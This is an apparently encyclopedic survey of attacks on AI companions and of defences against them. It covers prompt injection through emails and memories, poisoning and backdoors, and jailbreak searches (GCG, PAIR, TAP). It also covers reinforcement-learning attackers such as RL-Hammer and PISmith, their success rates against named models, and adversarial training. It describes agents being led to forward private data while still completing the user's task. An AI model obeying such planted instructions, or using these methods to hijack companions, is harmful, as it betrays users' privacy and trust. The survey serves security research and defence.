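# Machine Learning in Attacks on AI Companions and in Their Defence

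## What an AI companion is and where it can be attacked

An AI companion is a chatbot that has a lasting character or memory and that a person uses for a continuing relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. All of them generate their replies with a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Many companions also keep notes on past conversations, and some can search the web, open a user's mail or carry out tasks.

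These abilities give attackers several ways to attack a companion, and both attackers and defenders now use machine learning. Attackers use language models to search for inputs that make a companion misbehave, to write convincing fraudulent messages and to help produce malicious code. They also corrupt the data a companion learns from or retrieves. Defenders train models on such attacks, build classifiers to recognise them and use models to find software flaws before anyone exploits them. Most published experiments test general assistants or software agents with memory rather than dedicated companion apps, so it matters which system a result comes from.

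Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, gave a workable definition of a dedicated companion app. The app must have a persistent social character, meaning a recognisable identity that continues from one session to the next. It must allow open conversation in free text, which excludes games where the user picks from fixed answers. It must also use an AI model to generate the replies, which excludes older chatbots that follow a script. Because outsiders can't check all of this, the researchers asked whether a person looking for a companion would reasonably believe, from the store page, that the app met the criteria.

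In October 2025 researchers searched Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" and collected 881 listings. They discarded apps that did not meet their criteria and apps whose characters only did a job (a "tattoo designer", for example), then merged duplicates, which left 489 apps. In December one researcher tested 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten drawn at random from the rest of the top 10% by number of reviews, and ten from the remaining 90%. For each app, the researcher registered, explored the menus, held a scripted chat of nine messages and tried to delete the account. The sample leans towards popular apps, and the counts describe those 30 apps rather than the market.

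Brigham and colleagues studied only the interface. They did not examine servers or weaknesses in the underlying models, and they left to future work how those weaknesses combine with emotional manipulation and lasting relationships. They also excluded general-purpose chatbots, because people probably approach ChatGPT with different expectations than they bring to an "AI girlfriend". This scope is sensible for a study of app design but too narrow for a study of attacks, since an attacker works on the model, the memory and the tools, and general assistants have all of these. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on stored memories, notes that widely used commercial assistants already keep persistent memory, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test suite for similar attacks, describes memory across sessions as a defining feature of the most advanced AI agents.

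A general assistant with memory also counts as an AI companion when somebody uses it as one, and people do so on a large scale. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adult American internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. The systems they use are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and similar assistants, according to an Arabic newspaper report on the survey, Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*. YouGov did the fieldwork in May 2026. It approached more than 4,000 adults and drew a representative subsample of 1,000 who use AI in this way, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace*. By comparison, 49% of American adults ever use a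 chatbot for any purpose, according to the February 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026).

### One message through the system

Suppose a user tells her companion that she is nervous about a hospital appointment and asks when she has to be there. Software on the company's server builds a longer text around her message and sends the whole text to the model. An attacker can interfere with nearly every part of that text.

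The character instructions come at the top and set out who the companion is and what it must not do. The developer usually writes them, but on 16 of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined, users could create characters and publish them for others, so a stranger may have written the description of a user's companion. If the app places that description among the model's instructions, a malicious author can insert instructions before the conversation begins. Brigham and colleagues did not test this attack. Attackers may also want to read the instructions, which companies often treat as trade secrets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the hidden instructions for certain pairs of models and datasets.

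The software adds notes from long-term memory below the instructions. To choose them, it turns the new message into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and picks the stored notes with the nearest embeddings. These may include a false note planted by an attacker. The message itself follows the notes, and it is the obvious means of attack when the user is the attacker. Researchers call an attempt to get past the model's restrictions a jailbreak. One family of jailbreaks asks the model to take on a persona that conflicts with its safety training, and a companion already plays a persona in normal use.

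The language model then continues the assembled text. How it does so depends on its training, which an attacker may have poisoned months earlier by corrupting the training data. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Companies that make AI companions often build on another firm's model, and they may train it further on their customers' conversations. In the sample of 30 apps, nine had policies stating explicitly that user content is used for training, and another 14 had policies with vague wording such as "improving our services".

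The model needs a tool to find the time of the appointment. It requests a search of the user's mail, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the text of the messages it finds to the input for another pass through the model. Anyone can send the user an email, so an attacker can put instructions in one, or in a web page. If the model reads and follows them, this is an indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to a basic property of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

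Finally, the reply goes back to the app. Most replies only appear on the screen, but an app may also use the model's output to fill part of a web page or to build a command that runs without human supervision. A manipulated reply can then do damage outside the conversation. The app also has the usual flaws of software, and it relies on third-party packages and add-ons that may contain malicious code.

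### Describing an attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* provides the standard vocabulary for this field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2025 and still lists that edition as final on its website. Recent surveys still use it as a reference point, including *SoK* (2026), which maps ways to build a prompt injection. The NIST report covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity. It describes attackers mainly by their goals, knowledge and access.

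The NIST taxonomy distinguishes four goals. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce output that serves the attacker (a violation of integrity), extract private information, or lift the restrictions its owner has placed on it. In a companion, these might mean a partner who stops answering, a friend who recommends a fraudulent investment, a leaked diary, and a character that gives instructions for a crime. The user is often the victim in the first three cases and typically the attacker in the fourth.

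Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters and any defences. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and see answers. Anything in between is called gray-box. Few outsiders have full knowledge of a commercial product, but researchers study the white-box case to see how a defence holds up against the best-informed attacker. The case also has some practical relevance to companions, because an app may run on a model whose parameters anyone can download, and attack inputs found on such a model sometimes work on closed models too.

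An attacker who can type into the chat window has query access. One who controls a web page or an email that the companion will process has what NIST calls resource control. An attacker may also control some of the training data, or the model itself. Small differences in the assumed access change what a result means. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker is a regular user without special privileges, whose planted records later mislead another user. That can happen only where several people's conversations feed the same memory, which should not be the case for a private companion. *Trojan Hippo Bench* describes this assumption as less realistic. It assumes that the user is trusted and that the attacker can get in only through outside content, such as a crafted email, which is closer to the position of someone attacking a stranger's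 companion.

NIST also classifies attacks by when they happen. Training-time attacks tamper with the data or the model before release, while inference-time attacks manipulate the finished model's inputs without changing the model. The timing affects repair, because a company can delete a malicious email, but a backdoor is stored in the model's parameters and, in some experiments, survived further safety training. Stored memories don't fit neatly into either category. Researchers call attacks on them "poisoning" because the corrupted data persist, but the model does not change, so under NIST's definitions a false memory is closer to a manipulated web page than to poisoned training data.

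### Measuring attacks, and using them twice

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach their goal. If there are N attempts, and yᵢ is 1 when attempt i succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

In large experiments, a second language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. Some studies report ASR@10, which counts a test case as broken if any of ten attempts works. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, ASR@10 would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a single-attempt ASR of 5% would become about 40%. In practice the rise is smaller because some cases are much harder than others, but an ASR is still hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

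*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to companionship, testing ten general language models in the role of a companion rather than deployed apps. It used 1,300 settings, each with an invented user, a matching character and a scenario. Another model played the user and pushed towards a specific harmful behaviour, such as manipulation, control or the encouragement of self-harm. The model under test was not told what was being tested. A judge then labelled each completed dialogue safe or unsafe. The average ASR was 9.80% in one-turn dialogues and 28.14% in seven-turn dialogues (the "7" in the paper's "ASR@7" counts turns, not attempts). Results varied widely between models. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.39% of dialogues and Qwen3-32B in 57.91%. A simulated user who steers towards a known weakness is harsher than most real users, so these figures do not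 estimate how often companions harm people.

Searching for inputs that make a model fail is dual-use research because attackers can exploit those inputs and defenders can use them as test cases or training examples. Liao and colleagues next used their unsafe dialogues to train a detector. They located the first harmful reply in each dialogue. The conversation up to the reply before it became an example of safe behaviour, and the same conversation with the harmful reply added became an example of unsafe behaviour. The detector trained on these pairs reached a macro-F1 of 68.31 out of 100 (a score that balances missed harms against false alarms and gives every category equal weight). This was a large improvement, 30.95 points above a policy-aligned version of the general-purpose detector gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, but the new detector still makes plenty of errors.

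Publication also helps both attackers and defenders. *Hidden in Memory* acknowledges this and defends publication by arguing that adversaries could plausibly develop similar methods themselves. This defence is reasonable when the attack is simple, but weaker when the researchers' main contribution is to make a difficult attack easy.

### What companionship adds

Much of the above would apply to any chatbot, but a companion differs first in the data it holds. In the Elon survey, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports, 39% of those who use AI for social or emotional purposes said that they sometimes tell it things they tell nobody else. Seven of the 30 dedicated companion apps that Brigham and colleagues tried asked about sexual and romantic interests at registration. Of the 27 apps whose privacy policies they could find, 19 stated that they collect users' conversations with the companion. Three apps disclosed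 on the Play Store that they do not encrypt user data. A thief who obtained such records could use them to blackmail users or to deceive them with personal details.

Users' trust also helps the attacker. In the same survey, 31% regarded their chatbot as a friend, and 36% agreed that it cares about their wellbeing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit users' trust in AI systems even when the work is research or office tasks. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that companions in particular build affiliation through a persistent shared history, and that somebody can exploit this affiliation. The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It includes a two-month study in which children found companion robots more engaging when the robots had persistent memory. Neither that study nor the Elon survey measured whether people follow a hijacked companion's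 advice more readily than a stranger's.

Finally, a long relationship gives an attacker time. In the seven-turn dialogues of Liao and colleagues, only 16.42% of the failures appeared in the companion's first reply and 43.56% came after the third turn, so a test that stops at one question would have missed most of them. The average attack success rate rose by 9.91 points between one turn and three, 5.37 between three and five, and only 3.06 between five and seven, when it fell slightly for two of the ten models. It is unclear how far the rise continues in longer relationships, since seven turns take a few minutes and some people keep the same companion for years.

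## How attackers search for inputs that make a model misbehave

To write an adversarial input by hand, an attacker types a message, reads the reply and changes the wording. Machine learning automates this search. The earliest methods needed the model's internal parameters, later ones needed only its replies, and the most recent train a second language model to write the attacks. The experiments below used classifiers, chat models and software agents rather than dedicated companion apps.

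### Many small changes to an image

The principle is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If the input is an image, each feature might be the brightness of one pixel, and the classifier might answer "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most a small amount ε. To push the score up as far as possible, she raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one. Each change adds ε times the absolute value of the weight, so the score rises by

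ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average absolute weight. With 1,000 features, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, each feature contributes only 0.001 on average, but the score shifts by 1.0. Every image that scored between −1 and 0 changes from "dog" to "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out: if all the weights had the same absolute value, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.03.

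Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and carried it over to neural networks. A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input x a linear function may approximate its cost J, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇J(x).

The gradient ∇J(x), which records how fast the cost rises as each feature changes, now plays the part of the weights. By the same reasoning as before, the most damaging change within the limit ε is

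η = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss once and moves every input feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. A simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Different models often misclassified the same altered image, which the researchers attributed to the models' linearity.

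*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the gradient-sign attack, that an image and its altered version lie in a region where the network behaves linearly. It found that they did not, and that the network was less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The formula therefore gives a useful direction for an attack without fully explaining why networks are vulnerable. For AI companions, the attack is only historical background, because it needs the model's parameters and inputs that can change by tiny amounts, and text can't change that way.

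### Swapping characters and words

An attacker can make a pixel 2% brighter but can't change the word "friend" by 2%. A language model turns words into lists of numbers, and an attacker with the model's parameters could compute a gradient for those numbers. However, a small step along the gradient would usually produce a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to anything a person can type.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose among real substitutions instead. They represented each character as a list of zeros with a single one at the character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b moves the one, and the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

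change in cost ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every possible substitution at every position, whereas testing each substitution directly would take a separate run of the model. The attacker makes the most promising change, recomputes the gradient and repeats the process, working on several partly altered texts at once.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four subjects. Their method fooled it on more than 90% of the stories, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. To fool it at 50% confidence, they changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Human readers classified the altered stories almost as accurately as the clean ones, with median accuracies of 85.71% and 87.49%.

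Attacks that replace whole words were harder to find. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes what the review means, so the classifier should label it differently. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements likely to preserve the meaning, they found successful attacks of one or two words for 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

Someone attacking a chat model doesn't have this problem, because the added text need not mean anything. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced an attack, now known as GCG, that leaves a forbidden request unchanged and uses gradients to search for a string to put after it that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. A single string could work for many different requests, and some strings also worked on models whose parameters the researchers could not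 see.

GCG works less well for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used it to plant instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. It succeeded in 32% of cases against Llama-3.1-8B, an open model without special protection, and in 5% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to ignore such instructions. GPT-4o's parameters are secret, so the researchers had to reuse strings found on other models, and the best string worked in 1% of cases. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, explain part of the difference. A jailbreak requires the model to be generally compliant, but an injection usually requires it to use a particular tool with exactly the right details, such as the attacker's email address, and a string that makes the model more agreeable may not make that action more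 likely.

### Rewriting failed attempts

A language model can also search for attacks written in ordinary prose, and it needs only black-box access to the target. The attacker gives the model a goal, and it writes a text to which the target responds. It then revises the text based on that response. A method called PAIR does this as a conversation over several rounds. Another, TAP, develops several revisions in parallel, like branches of a tree, and drops the weak ones. Both were designed for jailbreaks, but other researchers have since adapted them to prompt injection.

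*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewriting attacks succeed against a model that resists injection. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of the protected model above, TAP succeeded in 11% of cases and PAIR in 16%, averaged over 13 datasets of question answering, document retrieval and long texts. On InjecAgent, a test in which an agent makes a single decision after reading planted text, TAP succeeded in 40% of cases against GPT-4o-mini. Against GPT-5-nano, TAP succeeded in 8% and PAIR in 1%. These methods also require an attacker to repeat the whole search for every new case.

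In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries an attack needs by letting the attacker keep what it learned. Their system, PIMiner, builds a library of attack strategies on some models, then applies it to a new one with about ten queries per case. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini-2.5-Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude-Sonnet-4.5. Rewriting therefore remains a serious method when the attacker can reuse earlier discoveries. An attacker can also store these discoveries in the parameters of the model that writes the attacks, instead of in a library.

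### Training a model to attack

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on rewards for its outputs. Here the attacker model writes an injection, the target model reads it during a task, and a program checks whether the target did what the attacker wanted. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Take the user from the previous section, who asks her companion when she has to be at the hospital. A training case z consists of her request, the mail that the companion reads and the attacker's goal, such as having the companion forward a private message. The attacker model π, with adjustable parameters φ, writes an injected text p to go into the mail. If r(z, p) is the reward, training looks for the parameters that maximise

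R(φ) = E_z E_p [ r(z, p) ],

where E_z is the average over cases and E_p the average over the texts that the attacker model might write for each case. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, R(φ) is simply the success rate of a single attempt on the training cases. Nothing in the formula requires access to the target's parameters.

Most of the attackers in this line of work learn by comparing attempts within a group. The attacker model writes K texts for the same case, and the training program computes an advantage for each one:

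Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so the successful wording strongly influences the next version of the attacker. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the eight queries.

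This explains why training stalls against a strong target. If each attempt succeeds with chance s, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

The first subtracted term is the chance that all K attempts fail, and the second is the chance that all succeed. The attacker learns equally little in either case. For K = 8, the chance that a group is informative is 83% when s is 0.2, but only 0.8% when s is 0.001. When s is practically zero, the attacker learns from none of the groups.

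Wen and colleagues saw this happen with groups of eight. Plain reinforcement learning reached a success rate of about 60% against the unprotected Llama model but stayed near zero against protected and commercial ones. Training on the unprotected model first did not help, because the attacker settled on habits that failed against the others. Their method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker against an easy and a difficult target together and gives partial credit for beating one of them, so tricks learned on the easy target can occasionally earn a reward on the difficult one. On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, it reached 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. Wen and colleagues state that it achieved at least 80% on every target, but their own results for GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet (77%) are lower.

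In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues report that when successes are rare, the attacker copies the few texts that worked, so its output becomes repetitive and it stops exploring before it finds anything better. To counter this, they rewarded variety while successes were scarce and gave each rare success more weight. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, plain reinforcement learning had an average single-attempt success rate of 5% over the 13 datasets, compared with 87% for PISmith. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the reward for variety and to 57% without the extra weight. The attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of the datasets, so it had not simply memorised answers to the test.

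Chen and colleagues dealt with the lack of rewards by grading failures. Another language model compares each new attempt with the best one so far and estimates which is closer to succeeding, so the attacker can learn even while every attempt fails. Their attacker model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and could make up to 260 queries per case. On AgentDojo, it succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of six handwritten templates. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded in 11.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the best template. The attacker trained on each case separately until it succeeded or ran out of queries, so its success rates reflect many attempts and are not comparable with single-attempt rates.

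Chen and colleagues also rewarded the attacker when the target still completed the user's own task. Under the resulting attacks, GPT-5-nano completed those tasks in 90% of cases, compared with 80% without any attack. Injections that leave the user's task intact are more worrying for a companion, because a user who gets the right appointment time has little reason to suspect that the companion has also forwarded her mail.

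### Reaching the models of 2026

*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of how to harden agents against injections, names RL-Hammer and PISmith as the state of the art among trained attackers. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in September 2026 on newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra, and neither method succeeded once. Only one other trained attacker, OpenAI's unreleased GPT-Red, had reportedly succeeded against models of this class.

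The test was AgentDyn, which Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built because they found existing tests too simple. It simulates shopping, work on the code-sharing site GitHub and everyday errands, using tools such as email, online banking and a calendar. Each area has 20 user tasks, each combined with nine or ten malicious tasks, for a total of 560 cases. A user task takes about seven steps on average, against three and a half in AgentDojo, and the agent can't plan every step in advance. The web pages and messages also contain harmless instructions that the agent has to follow, such as a request to log in before paying, so it can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it finds there.

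Yin, Jin and colleagues started from a freely available model with four billion parameters and kept PISmith as the learning method. They trained it against a series of increasingly robust models, moving on to a new one only when the attacker could already beat it occasionally. Within ten attempts, the trained attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra.

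A measurement taken before the last stage of training supports the formula's explanation. One version of the attacker had failed in all 1,800 of its attempts on Terra, and after training against Terra it still broke only 1.6% of the cases in ten attempts. Another version started with at least one success in 6.1% of the cases, and the same training raised that to 45.0%. Its initial success rate was far too low to be useful as an attack, but high enough for it to start learning.

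The overall figures slightly overstate the attacker's success on new cases, because the 560 cases include the 180 GitHub cases it trained on. Against Terra, it broke 58.3% of the GitHub cases, 45.0% of the everyday errands and 31.7% of the shopping cases, or about 39% without the GitHub cases. It was less successful on AgentDojo, on which it had not trained at all, breaking 29.9% of the cases against Terra. Giving the target more time to reason made little difference. On AgentDyn, the attacker broke 48.4% of the cases at Terra's low reasoning setting and 43.6% at its high one.

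The attacks changed as the targets became more robust. An attacker trained only against an older, weaker model wrote blunt orders to abandon the user's task, which recent models reject. Later attackers left the user's task in place and presented the malicious action as part of it. A defence that looks for hostile or commanding language would probably miss many of these later attacks.

### What ten attempts achieve

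The attacker's success rate on Terra was 18.3% per attempt. For equally hard cases and independent attempts, the formula for ASR@10 in the previous section would give

1 − (1 − 0.183)¹⁰ ≈ 87%.

The measured figure was 45.0%. The table below shows the same gap for other targets on AgentDyn. The values in the third column come from applying the formula to the measured rate for one attempt. The attacker had trained on the two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, but not on the other four.

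| Target model | One attempt | Ten attempts if all cases were equally hard | Ten attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | over 99.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 91% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 78% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 49% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 25% | 7.3% |

The gap arises because some cases are much harder than others. The Terra figures fit well with an extreme split in which this attacker never succeeds in 55% of the cases and succeeds on about 40% of attempts in the other 45%. The average success rate per attempt would then be 18.3%, and ten attempts would break nearly all of the vulnerable cases and none of the others. The real distribution is surely less clear-cut, but repetition evidently helps most where the target is already weak.

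The risk these numbers indicate for companions depends on whether an attacker targets many people or one. An attacker who sends the same kind of email to thousands of people can profit from the easy cases and doesn't need to succeed with any particular person. Someone who wants to reach one person's companion may have as little chance on the tenth attempt as on the first, because success depends on what that person happens to ask for and on what the attacker wants done.

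However, "hard" here means hard for one particular attacker. Trained attackers tend to repeat themselves, so ten attempts may be ten versions of one idea. Wen and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding the attacker for varying its texts, but it often earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. When Yin, Jin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Muse Spark 1.2, the share of cases it broke in ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%, which means it broke most of the cases that the earlier version had failed to break.

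### Attacks that carry over to other models

An outside attacker often doesn't know which model a companion runs on, and the company may replace the model at any time. An attack is then useful only if it transfers, meaning it works on models other than the one the attacker developed it on.

The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker trained against one model works on others. The RL-Hammer attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 70% of cases on Meta-SecAlign-70B and 56% on Gemini-2.5-Flash, but in 1% on GPT-5 and none on Claude-3.5-Sonnet. The attacker trained against GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of cases on that model but in none on GPT-5, which belongs to the same family. Wang and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often generalise poorly to new targets.

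A month later, Yin, Jin and colleagues, a team that shares several members with Wang's, reported much better transfer. With no further training, the attacker from the Terra experiment broke 47.3% of the cases on GPT-6 Luna in ten attempts. The same four-billion-parameter model had broken none before any training. Its success rate on six unfamiliar models ranged from 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It broke 87.1% of the cases on another of the six, a Qwen model that its developers had trained specifically to resist adaptive attacks. The additional training against Muse Spark 1.2 also carried over to version 1.3, where the attacker broke 73.9% of the cases even though Meta had reported improved resistance to injections.

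The two findings are compatible if the choice of training target matters. An attacker trained on a weak model learns tricks that work only on weak models, while one that has beaten a robust model may have found a weakness that many models share. The RL-Hammer results fit this only partly. The attacker trained on GPT-5 reached a 63% success rate on GPT-4o, but the one trained on Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a model that handwritten attacks hardly affected, reached 2%. Robust models can evidently also have weaknesses that other models don't share. Transfer also varies by target. The Terra attacker broke 7.3% of the cases in ten attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model of its family. *Climbing the Hill* included no Claude model among its targets.

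An attack developed on one model can transfer to another, so a company that runs an AI companion can't prevent such attacks by keeping the name of its underlying model secret. Old attacks may also remain partly effective after the company updates to a newer version. Nor can the company rely on noticing an attacker's preparations, since these can take place entirely on other firms' models.

### From simulated tasks to real companions

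All of these tests took place in simulated environments, with invented users, mailboxes and bank accounts. Besides being safer, the simulations in AgentDojo and AgentDyn let a program check what the agent did, such as whether it sent the money to the right account, so no other model has to judge the results. But the simulated agents lack many of the protections that a commercial product may have, such as filtering incoming text, asking the user to confirm a payment or blocking an account that behaves strangely. None of the AgentDyn tasks involves the features particular to a companion, such as a lasting character, years of stored conversation or an emotionally attached user. None of this work tested whether a companion's persona makes injections easier or harder.

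In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker model also received the user's exact request and a description of where its text would appear, so it could fit the injection to both. Someone who emails a stranger's companion usually has to guess what the user will ask when the companion reads the email. The guess may be easy for routine requests such as "summarise my new mail" and very difficult for others. The published success rates therefore probably overstate what an outsider could achieve with a single email, although an attacker could train on many possible requests at once.

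RL-Hammer also needs many queries. Its training set contained 310 malicious goals, and the attacker made eight attempts at each in every one of 40 rounds, about 99,000 trial injections in all. The training program received immediate feedback on whether each one had succeeded. An outsider attacking a live companion would rarely get such clear feedback and would risk discovery long before the end. Chen and colleagues raise a related objection, that RL-Hammer inserts an easier model into the target's environment during training, which few real attackers could do. Their own method requires feedback on whether the injected action took place and, in one version, also on whether the user's task succeeded. They consider this realistic mainly for attackers who practise in an environment of their own or for companies that test their own products.

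An attacker can avoid most of these difficulties by training against an imitation of the companion. Anyone can buy access to many commercial models, build a rough imitation around one of them and run as many queries as they can afford. Yin, Jin and colleagues used only the public interfaces of the models they attacked. They could not afford to train against GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report only how the attacker they had trained against Terra performed on it. It succeeded in 2.9% of attempts on Sol, which is higher than its 1.9% success rate on Terra at the start of training, so a group with more money might be able to continue the training from there.

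## Training companions against automated attackers

A developer can use the attacks from the previous section to train a model. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, trains it to respond properly to those attacks, and then attacks the improved version. The experiments below tested general assistants and software agents. Some of the agents read mail and calendars, as a companion might, but none was a dedicated companion app.

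### The worst attack allowed

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a model's average error small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even when an attacker picks the worst input:

min_θ E_z [ max_{p ∈ P(z)} L(θ; z, p) ].

Here θ stands for the companion's parameters, z for a case such as the user's question about her hospital appointment, and p for the text the attacker adds. P(z) is the set of texts the attacker may add, for example anything that fits in the body of one email. The loss L is high if the companion obeys the added text or fails to answer the user. The attacker solves the inner maximisation problem, and the developer solves the outer minimisation problem.

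If L is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the part in square brackets equals 1 if any allowed text works. A companion that fails on one text in a million scores as badly as one that fails on half of them, because the attacker chooses the text.

Developers can't try every possible email, so they replace the maximum loss with the loss on the best attack their search finds. That loss can't exceed the maximum, so the measured error is a lower bound, and a stronger search may reveal a larger error. The gradient-sign method finds a useful attack on images in one step, but the search is far slower for text. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) put the fastest gradient-based attacks on language models at about one minute of GPU time per example in *SecPO*. At that rate, the attacks alone would take about 320 GPU-hours for one pass through their 19,157 training examples.

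### Training on a fixed list

A developer who trains on a fixed list of attacks replaces P(z) with that list. Training can reduce the loss to zero on every listed attack while still leaving it at its maximum on an attack outside the list. If all the listed attacks share a simple cue, such as a commanding tone, the model can learn to react to that cue without learning to distinguish the user's instructions from other people's.

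Meta-SecAlign, the training recipe used for the protected models in the previous section, builds its examples from simple templates. Chen, Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, then attacked the trained model. Six fixed templates together succeeded in 1.8% of cases. A genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most promising attacks, succeeded in 89.1% of cases within 800 attempts, and the trained attacker PISmith succeeded in 95.1% within ten attempts.

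The gap also appears in commercial models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with existing injections and then with up to 64 attempts that an attacker adapted to the agent. The success rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and from 2.05% to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, partly because the attacker had more attempts. Against GPT-5.5, attacks meant only to change the agent's answer succeeded in 81.43% of cases, compared with 28.52% for attacks meant to make it change something in an application. This difference matters for companions because much of the harm a hijacked companion could do lies in what it tells the user.

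A trained attacker can also produce a narrow range of attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added attacks generated by RL-Hammer to the templates in a small model's training data. The generated attacks clustered around two patterns. Across five kinds of attack that the model had not seen, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but on one of the five it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a genetic search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases. The model also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks when it was not under attack, 49.5%, down from 61.9%.

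### One round of GPT-Red

OpenAI trains the attacker together with the models it attacks, so that the attacks change as the defences improve. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues described this attacker in *GPT-Red* (July 2026). They call the method self-play because the attacker and the defenders learn by competing with each other. Both sides start as capable reasoning models, and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5.

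A round begins with a task, a set of files and a choice of defender. Suppose the task is to find out when a user has to be at the hospital, and the defender will look in her email. (The example is invented, but the training did include tasks with Gmail and Google Calendar.) The training program picks a place for the attack, here the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original email.

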